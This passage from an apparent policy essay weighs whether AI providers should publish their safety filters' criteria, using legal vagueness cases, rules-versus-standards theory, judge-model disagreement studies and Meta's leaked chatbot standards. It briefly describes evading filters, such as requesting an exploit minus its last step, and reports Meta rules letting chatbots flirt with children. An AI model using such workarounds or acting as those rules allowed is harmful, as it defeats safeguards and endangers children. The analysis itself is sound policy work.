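The European Court of Human Rights reached a comparable standard from a different text, the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows governments to restrict free expression only in ways "prescribed by law". Sunday Times v. United Kingdom (1979) arose after English courts barred a newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, while families were suing the company that sold it. The ban rested on the law of contempt of court, which judges had developed without a statute.

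The European Court held that a law must be accessible, meaning that people can find the rules that apply to them. It must also be foreseeable, meaning that they can predict the consequences of an action to a reasonable degree, if necessary with advice, though the Court accepted that complete certainty is unattainable. The English law met both requirements, but the United Kingdom still lost because the Court considered the ban unnecessary in a democratic society. The Court later adapted these requirements to secret surveillance in Malone v. United Kingdom (1984).

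Accessibility is easy to overlook in American cases because the disputed law is almost always a public text. With safety filters, it is often the main problem. Even if a provider wrote a precise constitution with a worked example for every borderline request, users could not foresee what the filter would block if the provider kept the document private.

### The argument applied to safety filters

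The fair-notice argument for publishing a filter's criteria has five premises:

1. People should be able to know what a rule forbids before anyone penalises them for breaking it.
2. This principle applies to AI providers as well as governments.
3. Providers penalise users when their filters block requests.
4. Users cannot learn from what providers now publish which requests the filters will block.
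5. Publishing more of the criteria would let them learn it.

Even if all five are true, they give providers only a reason to publish, and the danger of helping people evade the filters might outweigh it.

The principle that rules should be knowable is widely accepted, but no court has read it as a right to certainty. In *Grayned*, the justices accepted a word like "disturb" because its context narrowed its meaning, and the European Court asks only for reasonable foresight. The principle therefore supports a demand for clear rule text much better than a demand for "exact" criteria. It is also weakest for the people a filter exists to stop. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court repeated that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague for others. Similarly, someone who wants a recipe for nerve gas doesn't need a worked example to know that the filter applies to them,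 so notice matters mainly to people whose requests are near the line.

One objection to the premise about providers is that a provider is not a state. *Papachristou* relied on people's right to know "what the State commands or forbids", and a state can imprison people who never agreed to its rules, whereas Anthropic cannot imprison anyone and its customers can leave. Similarly, a shopkeeper who refuses to sell fireworks to a stranger does not owe him a written policy.

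The objection that customers can leave a private provider is only as strong as their alternatives. A biologist who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI may meet a similar block. She could download an open model and run it without the provider's filter, but its answers would be weaker. Often she didn't choose the provider at all, because her employer or the maker of the software she uses did. Private bodies that are hard to avoid already give notice of their rules, though not because of constitutional law. Employers hand out codes of conduct, and sports federations publish lists of banned drugs. The main question is whether the duty to give notice comes from the power to coerce or from making a rule that other people have to plan around. On either view a provider has some duty. If it comes from the power to coerce, it grows as alternatives disappear, so it would be much lighter for a small company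 with many rivals than for the few that offer the most capable models.

Whether a block is a penalty depends on the consequences that come with it. A user who gets a single refusal loses a few seconds and can reword the question and try again. A citizen cannot test a criminal law by committing the act to find out whether it is punished. When a block is isolated, the user can therefore learn by retrying much of what a citizen has to learn from legal notice.

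Retrying works less well where Anthropic charges for refusals or OpenAI extends its checks to a whole account. An honest user who sends ten versions of a question to find out what the filter allows behaves much like an attacker, so retrying can leave her worse off.

Account suspension is a penalty. A company whose product depends on one provider's model can lose its income overnight, like the citizen in Gorsuch's comparison who loses his business licence. If severity determines how much notice people deserve, as in *Dimaya*, providers owe the most precise notice about conduct that leads to suspension, and less about conduct that leads to one refused answer. A provider that bases suspensions on secret patterns of use still owes this notice, because it can describe the forbidden conduct without explaining how it detects it.

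Safety filters also lack an intent requirement, one of the features that loosened the test for Flipside, so innocent people trigger them as easily as guilty ones who use the same words.

Current publications leave users without enough information only about borderline requests, since Anthropic's pages already show how the filter should treat the clear ones. *Beckles* offers little support for a provider who argues that its usage policy gives enough notice and that the filter's constitution merely guides software, as sentencing guidelines guide judges. The guidelines were exempt from vagueness review because the statute had already fixed the outer limits of the sentence. A usage policy sets no such limit on a filter, which blocks requests that the policy allows if they fall within the filter's safety margin. Sotomayor's objection is also stronger here, because a filter, unlike a judge applying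 guidelines, cannot depart from its threshold.

Publishing more would help users to different degrees, depending on the layer:

- Rule text and boundary examples would help most, since they show how the provider intends to treat requests that fit two descriptions.
- A description of the safety margin would warn users that some allowed requests will fail anyway.
- A list of the responses to a block would tell them what they risk by asking.
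- The threshold itself would tell them almost nothing.
- Detection signals would seldom help honest users, except where they also catch innocent behaviour, as the research classifier's rule on ciphers does.

### Arbitrary enforcement by software

A classifier applies the same threshold to every account, and it can't single people out of dislike for the company they keep, as the Jacksonville police did. In that respect, a filter is less arbitrary than a police officer.

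Filters can still be arbitrary in other ways. Some verdicts depend on chance in training, as Gomez and colleagues found. A user whose question is blocked by chance gets no more explanation than Lawson did, though nobody chose to treat her badly. The people who write the constitution and set the threshold also have a great deal of discretion, and each of their decisions applies to millions of requests.

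In *Kolender*, the Court required minimal guidelines for enforcers. A provider can meet that requirement without publishing anything, by giving its staff a detailed constitution and testing the classifier against it. A public statute both informs citizens and restrains the police, so courts rarely have to ask which of these purposes publication serves. A secret constitution for a filter can restrain the provider's engineers without telling users what it prohibits, and outsiders have to trust that the engineers follow it.

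### A toxicology student and a penetration tester

A toxicology student preparing for an exam might ask Claude how organophosphate pesticides interfere with nerves, and why poisoning by some related compounds is much harder to treat. Nerve agents work by the same mechanism. Anthropic's August 2026 description of its biology filter allows coursework but not toxicology. Her question is both, so she has to guess which rule will prevail, which is the fault the Court found in *Connally*. Knowing the technical meaning of "toxicology" doesn't help her tell whether coursework is an exception to it.

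The user's case also resembles Johnson v. United States, because whoever decides whether her question is dangerous has to imagine the typical person who asks it and then decide how much risk is too much. Published rules could remove much of this uncertainty by tying the limit to something she can check, as the Rockford ordinance did. One such rule would be "We answer questions at the level of a standard textbook." It would still not tell her what the trained classifier will do.

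A court applying the American scale would probably forgive this vagueness, because the consequence in the app is only an answer from Claude Opus 5, which may be adequate for an exam. The more serious harm is that she might stop asking about poisons, as the citizens in *Grayned* steer away from a boundary they can't see. Two or three worked examples in the published rules would help her more than all of the filter's technical documentation.

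The penetration tester has a different complaint, which is that a clear rule covers legitimate work. A bank has hired her to attack its network and report the weaknesses, and she has its written permission. Anthropic lists penetration testing as high-risk dual use, which its filter blocks, so she has clear notice and would lose a vagueness challenge at once. The Court in *Hoffman Estates* made the same point about a hypothetical ban on all pipes. A seller of corncob pipes could object that the law was never meant for him, but not that it was vague. Publishing more detailed criteria would not solve the tester's problem, because she needs a narrower rule or verified access.

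Part of her work does raise a problem of notice, because how Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities depends on what other companies' models can find. Oklahoma's contractors faced a similar problem, since they had to match wages that other employers set and kept changing. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by naming the models it uses for comparison and saying when it last checked.

Verified access would raise the same problem as *Kolender*. If Anthropic doesn't publish what evidence of legitimacy it accepts, a freelance tester with a contract but no employer will be in Lawson's position, trying to satisfy whoever reviews her application.

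### Notice of a decision and its reasons

The student and the tester would both benefit from notice of a decision, which the vagueness cases hardly mention. Notice of a rule goes to everyone in advance and lets people plan. With notice of a decision, a person learns afterwards that a rule has been applied to her and why, and she can correct a mistake. A provider can give either kind without the other. For its hidden safeguard of June 2026, Anthropic gave users notice of the rule in the system card but did not notify them when it applied the rule to them.

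No document contains the line a safety filter enforces, so a provider can inform a user about that line only by telling her what happened to her own request. The provider also loses no precision by doing this, because it doesn't have to anticipate every case in a document.

American credit law shows how to give reasons without revealing a formula. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, a lender that refuses an application must be ready to give the applicant the specific principal reasons. It can't just say that she fell short of the required score or its internal standards. But it doesn't have to disclose that score or the points it gives for each factor, or explain why a factor counted against her. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

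| What the person learns | Refused credit applicant | User of a filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | "You did not reach our qualifying score", which Regulation B treats as insufficient | "We can't show this content" |
| The principal reason | "Length of employment" | "The question asks how to make a toxin more potent" |
| The formula | Points for each factor and the passing score | The classifier's weights, the request's score and the threshold |

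Anthropic's practice for developers falls between the first two rows. A label such as "bio" narrows down what triggered the filter, but the toxicology student would not know whether it was the pesticide, the comparison between compounds or a word in her attached file.

Lenders have an easier task, because a traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor and the lender can see where an applicant lost the most. A neural classifier produces one score. A provider could train it to report which entry in the constitution the request most resembles, or use a second model to explain the verdict, but the explanation might be plausible without giving the real grounds for the decision. Regulation B's commentary requires the stated reasons to describe the factors the lender actually used. The conflicting citations that Majumdar and colleagues found are a reason not to trust such explanations too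 far. A provider could test the explanations by removing the supposed cause from a sample of blocked requests and seeing whether the filter then lets those requests through.

Filter decisions also differ from credit decisions because people can test a filter repeatedly. A lender knows who the applicant is and decides her case once, and by the time she has changed jobs or paid off a debt, she is usually a better risk. Someone testing a filter can send hundreds of versions of a question in an afternoon, collect a reason for each, and change only the wording. A reason that names the relevant rule can give the student what she needs. Identifying the exact phrase that triggered the block would help her more, but it would also help anyone trying to disguise the same request.

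## Rules, standards and how precise the published text should be

A provider that publishes its filter's rule text still has to choose how detailed to make it. Legal scholars have long studied this as a choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what it forbids, as a speed limit of 100 km/h does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an "unreasonable speed", leaves that judgement until after someone has acted. American courts have upheld laws of both kinds, so the vagueness cases rule out only the vaguest texts. To choose among the rest, a provider has to compare the burdens each form places on the people who write it, apply it and try to obey it.

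### How each form goes wrong

A simple rule such as a 100 km/h speed limit is over-inclusive because it forbids driving at 110 on a dry, empty motorway, and under-inclusive because it allows 95 in thick fog. A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" avoids both problems if the person applying it judges well, but drivers can't tell beforehand what a particular judge will call unreasonable.

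Precision has several components, and they can conflict. Administrative lawyers ask whether a text is transparent (its words mean the same to everyone), accessible (people can apply it without much effort) and congruent (it covers the conduct it was meant to cover). For decades, US regulations barred anyone who had turned 60 from piloting an airliner. That rule was transparent and accessible, but it grounded healthy pilots of 61 and let unfit pilots of 50 fly. A ban on pilots who "pose an unreasonable risk" would match the purpose, but pilots would hardly know whether it applied to them. A formula combining age with twenty medical measurements might be clear and well matched, but few pilots could apply it themselves. A filter's working constitution is closer to that formula than to the age limit, because it can be clear in every line and still be too long for a biologist to consult before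 asking a question.

People also disagree about which mistakes matter more. The Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia favoured rules because they make judges decide like cases alike and limit the discretion of lower courts, as Amar et al. (2017) recount in *The Federalist Society 2016 National Lawyers Convention Showcase*. Kathleen Sullivan's 1992 survey of the Court's disputes found that defenders of standards also appeal to fairness, by which they mean that decisions should respond to real differences between cases. Duncan Kennedy's *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* treats the choice between rules and standards as one aspect of a larger moral, economic and political conflict. Scalia's argument has less force for filters, because one classifier with one threshold already applies the same test to every case, whereas courts rely on many judges. The case for precise published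 text therefore rests mainly on how it helps users.

Anthropic has taken a position on the choice between rules and standards for Claude's own behaviour. It did so in a document called a constitution, a name it also uses for the filters' separate rule texts. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the document on Claude's behaviour says that clear rules are predictable but warns that they "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgement can adapt.

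### When precision pays for itself

US government advisers have usually preferred precision. In 1970, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends procedures to federal agencies, urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to state its policies as rules "to the maximum feasible extent". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow explained how far precision is worth pursuing. He distinguishes rules from standards by when officials work out what the law requires, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard.

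Before issuing a rule, officials must investigate the conduct and decide which versions of it to forbid, but they do this only once. A standard takes less work to issue, but a judge has to investigate in each case, and everyone who wants to obey it has to predict the judge's conclusion or pay a lawyer to do so. Because that work recurs, which form takes less work overall depends on how often people will use the law. For example, it makes little sense to spend years writing a rule for a chemical that one factory will use once.

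Suppose a rule costs 100,000 more to write than a standard and saves 1.50 each time someone has to decide a case:

| | Standard | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Each decision | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Total after 10,000 decisions | 40,000 | 125,000 |
| Total after 66,667 decisions | about 153,300 | about 153,300 |
| Total after 10 million decisions | 20,020,000 | 5,120,000 |

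Let W be the cost of writing the rule or standard and d the cost per decision. The rule is cheaper once the number of decisions exceeds (W_rule − W_standard) / (d_standard − d_rule), which here is 100,000 / 1.50, or about 67,000. A filter that screened 10 million requests a day would pass that number in about ten minutes. Facebook followed the same logic when it moved from loose standards to detailed rules as the number of posts grew.

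Kaplow also separates timing from complexity. A rule can be simple ("no one over 60") or complex (the medical formula), and so can the reasoning a judge applies under a standard. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion come mostly from simplicity. A provider can therefore reduce them by adding exceptions to its rules, though this makes the text longer.

A classifier changes this calculation because it can apply a long, complex rule or a vague standard at almost the same very low cost. Suppose that 1.20 of the 1.50 saving came from the time of the person deciding and 0.30 from users working out in advance whether a request was allowed. Automation removes the 1.20, so the rule now pays for itself after about 333,000 decisions. The provider needs more requests than that, because most people ask about recipes or spreadsheets and never wonder about the filter. If one request in 1,000 comes from someone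 who does, the provider needs about 333 million requests, which takes about a month at 10 million a day.

In this example, the remaining savings from a precise text all come from users reading it, so a provider that keeps the text secret saves nothing. A precise text also improves the classifier, even if the text is secret. Anthropic's detailed rewrite of its biology constitution greatly reduced needless fallbacks before any user had read it.

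Casey and Niblett (2017) expect automation to make the choice between rules and standards obsolete. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, they predict that lawmakers will set a general goal and machines will translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands" covering every situation. They call these commands micro-directives. For example, a car might display the legal speed for a particular driver on a wet road at night. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that standards will benefit instead, because better search and prediction will make it easier to foresee how a court would apply them.

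Both forecasts depend on people learning the answer before they act. A safety filter does only part of what Casey and Niblett describe. It turns a general goal into a verdict on each request, but the user gets that verdict only after she has asked. A provider could let users check a question in advance without risk to their accounts, but people trying to get past the filter could use the same checks.

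### Why careful people stay further back than they need to

The Court in *Grayned* assumed that people keep well away from an unclear boundary. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) work out when that is true, and find that uncertainty can make people either more or less cautious. The paper supplies the mathematics for their 1984 article, *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*.

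Let x measure how far someone takes a risky activity, B(x) her benefit and L(x) the harm to others. The best level for society, x*, is the point where one more step adds as much harm as benefit. She doesn't know where the legal limit lies, so she estimates F(x), the probability that it lies below x and she will have to pay. If violators pay for all the harm they cause, she expects to gain B(x) − F(x)L(x). At x*, the value to her of going one step further is

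[1 − F(x*)] · L′(x*) − F′(x*) · L(x*)

where L′ is the harm the extra step adds and F′ is the rise in her probability of paying. The first term tempts her to go too far, since she may never pay for the extra harm. The second holds her back, since each step makes it likelier that she will pay for everything. She over-complies when the second term is larger.

Calfee and Craswell then replace L(x*) with D, the penalty for slightly exceeding the limit. Suppose F is 0.3, F′ is 0.1 and L′ is 1. If D is 10, the sum is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 and she holds back too much. If D is 2, the sum is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and she goes too far. The sum is zero when D is 7. A large penalty for a slight violation therefore makes people over-cautious.

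Calfee and Craswell's model assumes that the conduct does some harm. Most of the people a safety filter blocks are asking harmless questions, so for them L′ is zero, the first term disappears, and any penalty makes them hold back. The effect is slight when the penalty is one refused answer, but a biologist who could lose an account her laboratory depends on may avoid whole subjects that the filter would have allowed. She may hold back even more than the formula predicts, because the model assumes people don't mind risk. Providers therefore gain most from precise wording in the text that governs suspensions.

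Businesses often value clarity more than lenient treatment. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* describes large, well-advised corporations that lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favorable rules if they are clear. A company building a tutoring product on Claude might similarly prefer a stricter filter if clear criteria let it tell schools in advance which topics the product won't cover.

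### Keeping to the letter

A precise rule also shows people how to obey its words while defeating its purpose. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this "creative compliance" in 1991, and company accounting was one of their subjects. If the law counts a venture as a subsidiary only when the parent owns more than half of it, a company can own exactly half, control it by other means and leave the venture's debts out of the group's accounts. The company hides nothing about its shareholding and breaks no rule, so a more precise definition would only change how much it chooses to own.

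The most experience of this comes from tax law. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that taxpayers devise schemes to get round simple commands. Such avoidance can grow over time as advisers learn how close to the line their clients can go. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that people tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance.

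Someone could treat a filter's published rules in the same way. If the text forbids "complete working exploits", they can ask for one with the last step missing and supply that step themselves. This differs from evasion because the request is undisguised and the rule allows it.

Tax authorities respond by backing detailed rules with a general standard. Since 2013, the United Kingdom has had a general anti-abuse rule, which is a standard despite its name. It lets the authorities cancel the tax advantage from a scheme that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Before using it, they must consult an independent panel, whose opinions become public. Ordinary taxpayers can rely on the precise rules, and only people who build artificial schemes have to worry about the standard. A filter's published text could similarly end by reserving the right to block requests that together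 amount to something the rules forbid. The provider should apply this reservation only to clear cases, because using it broadly would bring back the uncertainty that the rules removed.

Creative compliance is a weaker objection to published filter rules than to tax rules for another reason. A tax authority without an anti-abuse provision has to accept any scheme the law allows, but no AI provider has promised to answer every request its text permits. The text can therefore be fairly precise without entitling a clever reader to anything. The filter's safety margin will also often catch the exploit with the missing step.

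### Experiments on ambiguous AI rule texts

All this assumes that more careful wording makes a text's meaning more predictable. Since 2025, several teams have tested this assumption by asking different AI models to apply the same written rules and counting how often the models disagree.

Disagreement is common when rules state broad values. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into simple commands. They had five open models judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations obeyed each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

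Small changes of wording removed most of the ambiguity in the rules that He and colleagues tried to repair. They chose five rules with high disagreement and had one model apply each using 12 ways of reading it, such as narrowly or according to its purpose. Software then searched for rewordings on which the readings agreed. The team measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the readings produce the same verdict. For a rule against torture and other cruelty, entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on 5,000 new conversations. But making a rule clearer also means choosing between its possible meanings. The original required an answer to "discourage and oppose" cruelty, while the revision required only that the answer not promote or condone it. Although most of the seven people who checked the change saw no substantial shift in meaning, an answer that describes torture neutrally would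 break the original and satisfy the revision.

A longer document can also be ambiguous because its parts conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values, and gave them to 12 models. Three of the 12 then judged whether the answers of the five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. One of the judges, o3, was also one of those five. All five failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of requests where their answers differed sharply. For some of these requests, no answer complied, because refusing violated the instruction to assume good intentions and answering violated a safety rule.

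The judges often disagreed too. Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a user asked how a bank decides on loans, and the model invented a teaching example. One judge accepted it, and another found a violation because the answer lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Users trying to predict a filter from a similar text would face the same uncertainty. But the requests were designed to be hard, so judges probably disagree much less on ordinary ones.

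Part of the disagreement comes from the reader, and no rewording would remove it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compared how several models applied the same principles. When asked again whether a principle was relevant, a single model gave the same answer in 87% of cases, and different models agreed less often. A provider that replaces the model behind its filter can therefore change how the filter applies the same text.

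The length of a text affects how a model applies each rule in it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec. The models judged every conversation against each rule separately, then against the whole set. Verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and nearly all of the changes were towards leniency when the models had the whole set. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old and the AI suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule on regulated advice when it read that rule alone, but not when it read all 57.

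The two procedures gave conflicting results for 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of that growth arises because Liao and colleagues count the whole set as violated if any single rule is, so stray errors accumulate. If a model wrongly reported a violation of each rule 2% of the time, it would report at least one among 57 rules in about 68% of conversations. The leniency still matters for published rules, because a user who reads one rule closely may expect a stricter filter than a model that reads the entire policy will enforce. Telling the models to go through the rules one by one helped three of them and made two worse. Training a model for consistency and restructuring the rules both reduced the conflict.

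*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) provides the best evidence that detailed definitions work. Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco, which sells AI security products. They compared one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with much longer ones, including a harassment definition with over 300 lines of conditions, exclusions and worked examples. Several models labelled 1,200 real conversations per category, and the researchers weighted the results to match normal traffic.

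| Disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations | Paragraph | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, intent to harass | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4, harassing content | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, harassing content | 66.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, intent in hate speech | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The first row shows a 57-fold reduction. The gain was smallest for hate speech, because one sentence already defines most of it. The smallest model, Nano, still made many mistakes with the long text, usually because it responded to harmful words and didn't apply the exclusions that followed. Small models are cheap enough to screen all traffic, so a provider that relies on one may write careful exceptions that its filter doesn't apply. Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since several models can make the same mistake.

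The long text was less useful to people. Three trained annotators who read it failed to agree on 301 of every 1,000 test conversations about non-violent crime, while three AI models failed to agree on 84. The annotators couldn't keep all the details in mind and relied on intuition instead. Ordinary users, who have no training and less patience, would probably do worse. Berlin and Swanda's paragraph definition also came from the long text, but it still produced very different verdicts on harassment and crime because it left out the decisions on borderline cases. A useful public version needs some of those decisions. Berlin and Swanda published none of the long texts, saying that their descriptions of harm and sample attacks could help people misuse AI.

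### One prohibition written three ways

A provider that wants its filter to stop help with hacking could publish the prohibition in any of these forms:

| Form | Published text |
|---|---|
| Standard | Block help that would substantially assist an unauthorised attack on a computer system. |
| Rule | Block any request for code that runs commands on, or copies files from, another computer. |
| Standard with examples | The standard above, followed by four decisions. Allow explanations of how published flaws work. Allow scripts for managing an organisation's own computers. Block working code that takes over a server, even if the user says the owner agreed. Block copies of real login pages that collect passwords. |

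Five requests show how much each text tells a user in advance:

| Request | Standard | Rule | Standard with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician wants a script to back up office computers overnight | Allow | Block | Allow |
| A man wants a copy of a bank's login page that emails him the passwords | Block | Allow | Block |
| A student asks how a published flaw lets attackers into a web server | Unclear | Allow | Allow |
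| A hired penetration tester wants code that takes over her client's server | Unclear | Block | Block |
| An analyst wants to find out which of his firm's servers have a published flaw | Unclear | Allow | Unclear |

Every user can tell from the rule whether a request is allowed, but the rule blocks the harmless technician and permits the password thief. The provider could add clauses to fix both cases, but would then have to look for others like the backup script and the fake login page. The standard gets the easy cases right but leaves the other three users unsure whether their requests are allowed, including the student, whom almost any provider would want to help.

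With four examples, the standard settles four of the five cases. The tester fares no better than under the rule, but the standard makes clear that permission from the client won't help. The standard also applies to requests the examples don't cover, so a man who asks for a slightly different fake login page can't argue that it is allowed because the list omits it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends much the same for the principles that guide AI models, which it considers too indeterminate to predict behaviour in new situations. It proposes adding human decisions on varied cases to show what each principle means.

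Examples don't remove every borderline case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where words have several meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but its boundaries are not. A detailed text can remove ambiguity and still be vague. The analyst's problem is vagueness, because everyone understands "substantially assist" but people could still disagree about whether a scan for weak servers counts.

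The provider should choose its examples by how often the cases come up, for the reason Kaplow gives. It can see from its records which harmless requests the filter blocks most often, and one published decision on a common request saves thousands of people from guessing. The examples in the table name kinds of request without quoting any, so they omit the sample attacks that led Berlin and Swanda to withhold their texts. When enough analysts ask about scanning, the provider can decide the question once and add a fifth example.

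## Legitimacy and hidden rules

A hidden rule can be objectionable even if nobody ever runs into it. Suppose a provider secretly set its filter to block help with organising a boycott of the provider, and no user happened to ask for any. Nobody would have lost an answer or needed fair notice of the rule, but the company would still have given itself the power to hinder its critics, and outsiders could not have objected because they did not know about it. This objection is about legitimacy, meaning whether the company is entitled to impose the rule on other people.

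### Why philosophers distrust secret rules

In *Truth versus Ashhurst*, the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham accused the judges of his day of making law the way a man makes laws for his dog, by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then beating it. Part of his complaint was that people weren't told the rules in advance, and the same complaint applies to a safety filter whose users learn its limits by being blocked. Bentham also suspected that lawyers loved the obscurity of their law, much as priests love the mysteries of their religion, because it kept other people dependent on them.

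In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, each of which corresponds to a requirement that rules must meet.

| Fuller's requirement | How current safety filters compare |
|---|---|
| Rules are general | Met: one constitution covers every request of a given kind |
| Rules are public | Partly met: providers publish categories and some examples, but seldom the rule text |
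| Rules apply only to later conduct | Mostly met, though checks on an account can count requests sent before a rule changed |
| Rules are clear | Met for easy cases, but not for a question that is both coursework and toxicology |
| Rules do not contradict each other | Partly met: entries overlap, as with repairing malware and taking it apart |
| People can obey them | Mostly met, but text in an attached file can trigger a block |
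| Rules stay fairly stable | Poorly met: Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology rules within two months of launch |
| Officials act as the rules state | Poorly met near the line, where the safety margin blocks requests that the published categories allow |

Fuller thought that a system failing completely on any one requirement was not law at all. A filter isn't law, but his reasons for making rules public apply more widely. Even if few people read a rule, publishing it lets the public criticise it and lets outsiders check whether officials follow it. Both reasons hold even when the reader isn't about to break the rule. The American lawyer Jonathan Manes notes in *Secret Law* (2018) that Fuller allowed for secret law in cases of "grim necessity".

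Immanuel Kant sets a stricter test for political principles in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test is hypothetical, so a government can pass it without publishing anything. The entry also shows why the test can't be applied mechanically. Police can't announce the date of a planned gang raid, but that doesn't make the raid unjust.

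David Luban's essay "The Publicity Principle" (1996) points out that whether a principle survives publication depends on how generally it is stated. "Police may raid criminals without warning" survives, while "police will raid this house on Tuesday" does not. Almost any principle will therefore pass if it is stated vaguely enough. Luban also suggests that failing after publication counts against a principle only if the response that defeats it is at least partly morally justified. Citizens are justified in refusing to cooperate with a scheme because it cheats them, but gangsters are not justified in fleeing a raid.

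The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that it may be right to do in private what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. John Rawls took the opposite position in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that people choosing principles of justice must assume that everyone will know them and will know that others know them too. In *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker traces this idea from Rawls back to Kant and defends a similar requirement for moral rules in general. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which do not yet include chatbots.

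Secret law became a practical problem after 2001, when the US government relied on unpublished legal opinions to justify torture, surveillance and targeted killing. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that secret law is wrong not only because it denies people notice of the rules, but also because it keeps citizens from knowing what their state does in their name. Manes counts as law any general rule that officials treat as binding, whether they call it an opinion or a manual. One of his examples is the No-Fly List. For years the government kept secret its criteria for adding and removing people, so a passenger turned away at the airport could not argue that she didn't meet them.

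Manes judges how objectionable a secret law is by how much it affects the public, how novel and unforeseeable it is, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy will last and how deep it goes. A filter's secret list of known disguises does well on most of these criteria because anyone can foresee that such a list exists and the provider has disclosed the category it protects. A secret category of forbidden subjects would do badly.

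### The argument applied to AI providers

The case for opening filters to outside criticism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety filters decide who can use an important tool, and for what.
2. Anyone who controls access to an important tool through general rules owes the people subject to them reasons that they can dispute.
3. People can't dispute the reasons for a rule unless they can see the rule.
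4. Providers should therefore publish the rules their filters enforce, unless publication would do greater harm.

Filters clearly control access to the most capable models, as biologists found when Anthropic launched Fable 5.

People can sometimes dispute a rule without seeing it. A biologist whose harmless question is visibly blocked can send it to the provider and complain. Individual complaints work badly against a rule that allows too much, because the users who benefit have no reason to complain. They also can't settle how many needless refusals are worth accepting to stop one dangerous answer, since that decision covers millions of requests and no single blocked user can see it.

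The error rates a provider accepts therefore matter more for legitimacy than for notice. They would do little to help a chemist predict whether the filter will block her question, but a university or a patients' group could use them to argue that the provider has struck the wrong balance. Publishing the raw threshold as well would not strengthen that argument.

Luban's version of Kant's test helps separate the other layers. If a provider published its detection signals, attackers would avoid them, but that wouldn't suggest the signals were unjust. If it published its rule text and the rule became impossible to defend because researchers or parents had good reasons to reject it, that would count against the rule. Attackers might also benefit from the rule text, which a provider has to weigh separately.

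### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products, according to the Reuters report, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

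The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. It could admire the body of a shirtless eight-year-old in affectionate terms, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as the article said the claim was untrue. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the system could instead produce one of her holding an enormous fish.

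These rules were for the models themselves, but like a filter's rules, they set out categories and give verdicts on borderline cases. Willison (2025) found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but also frustrating, because such documents are among the best guides to how these systems will behave.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the revised text.

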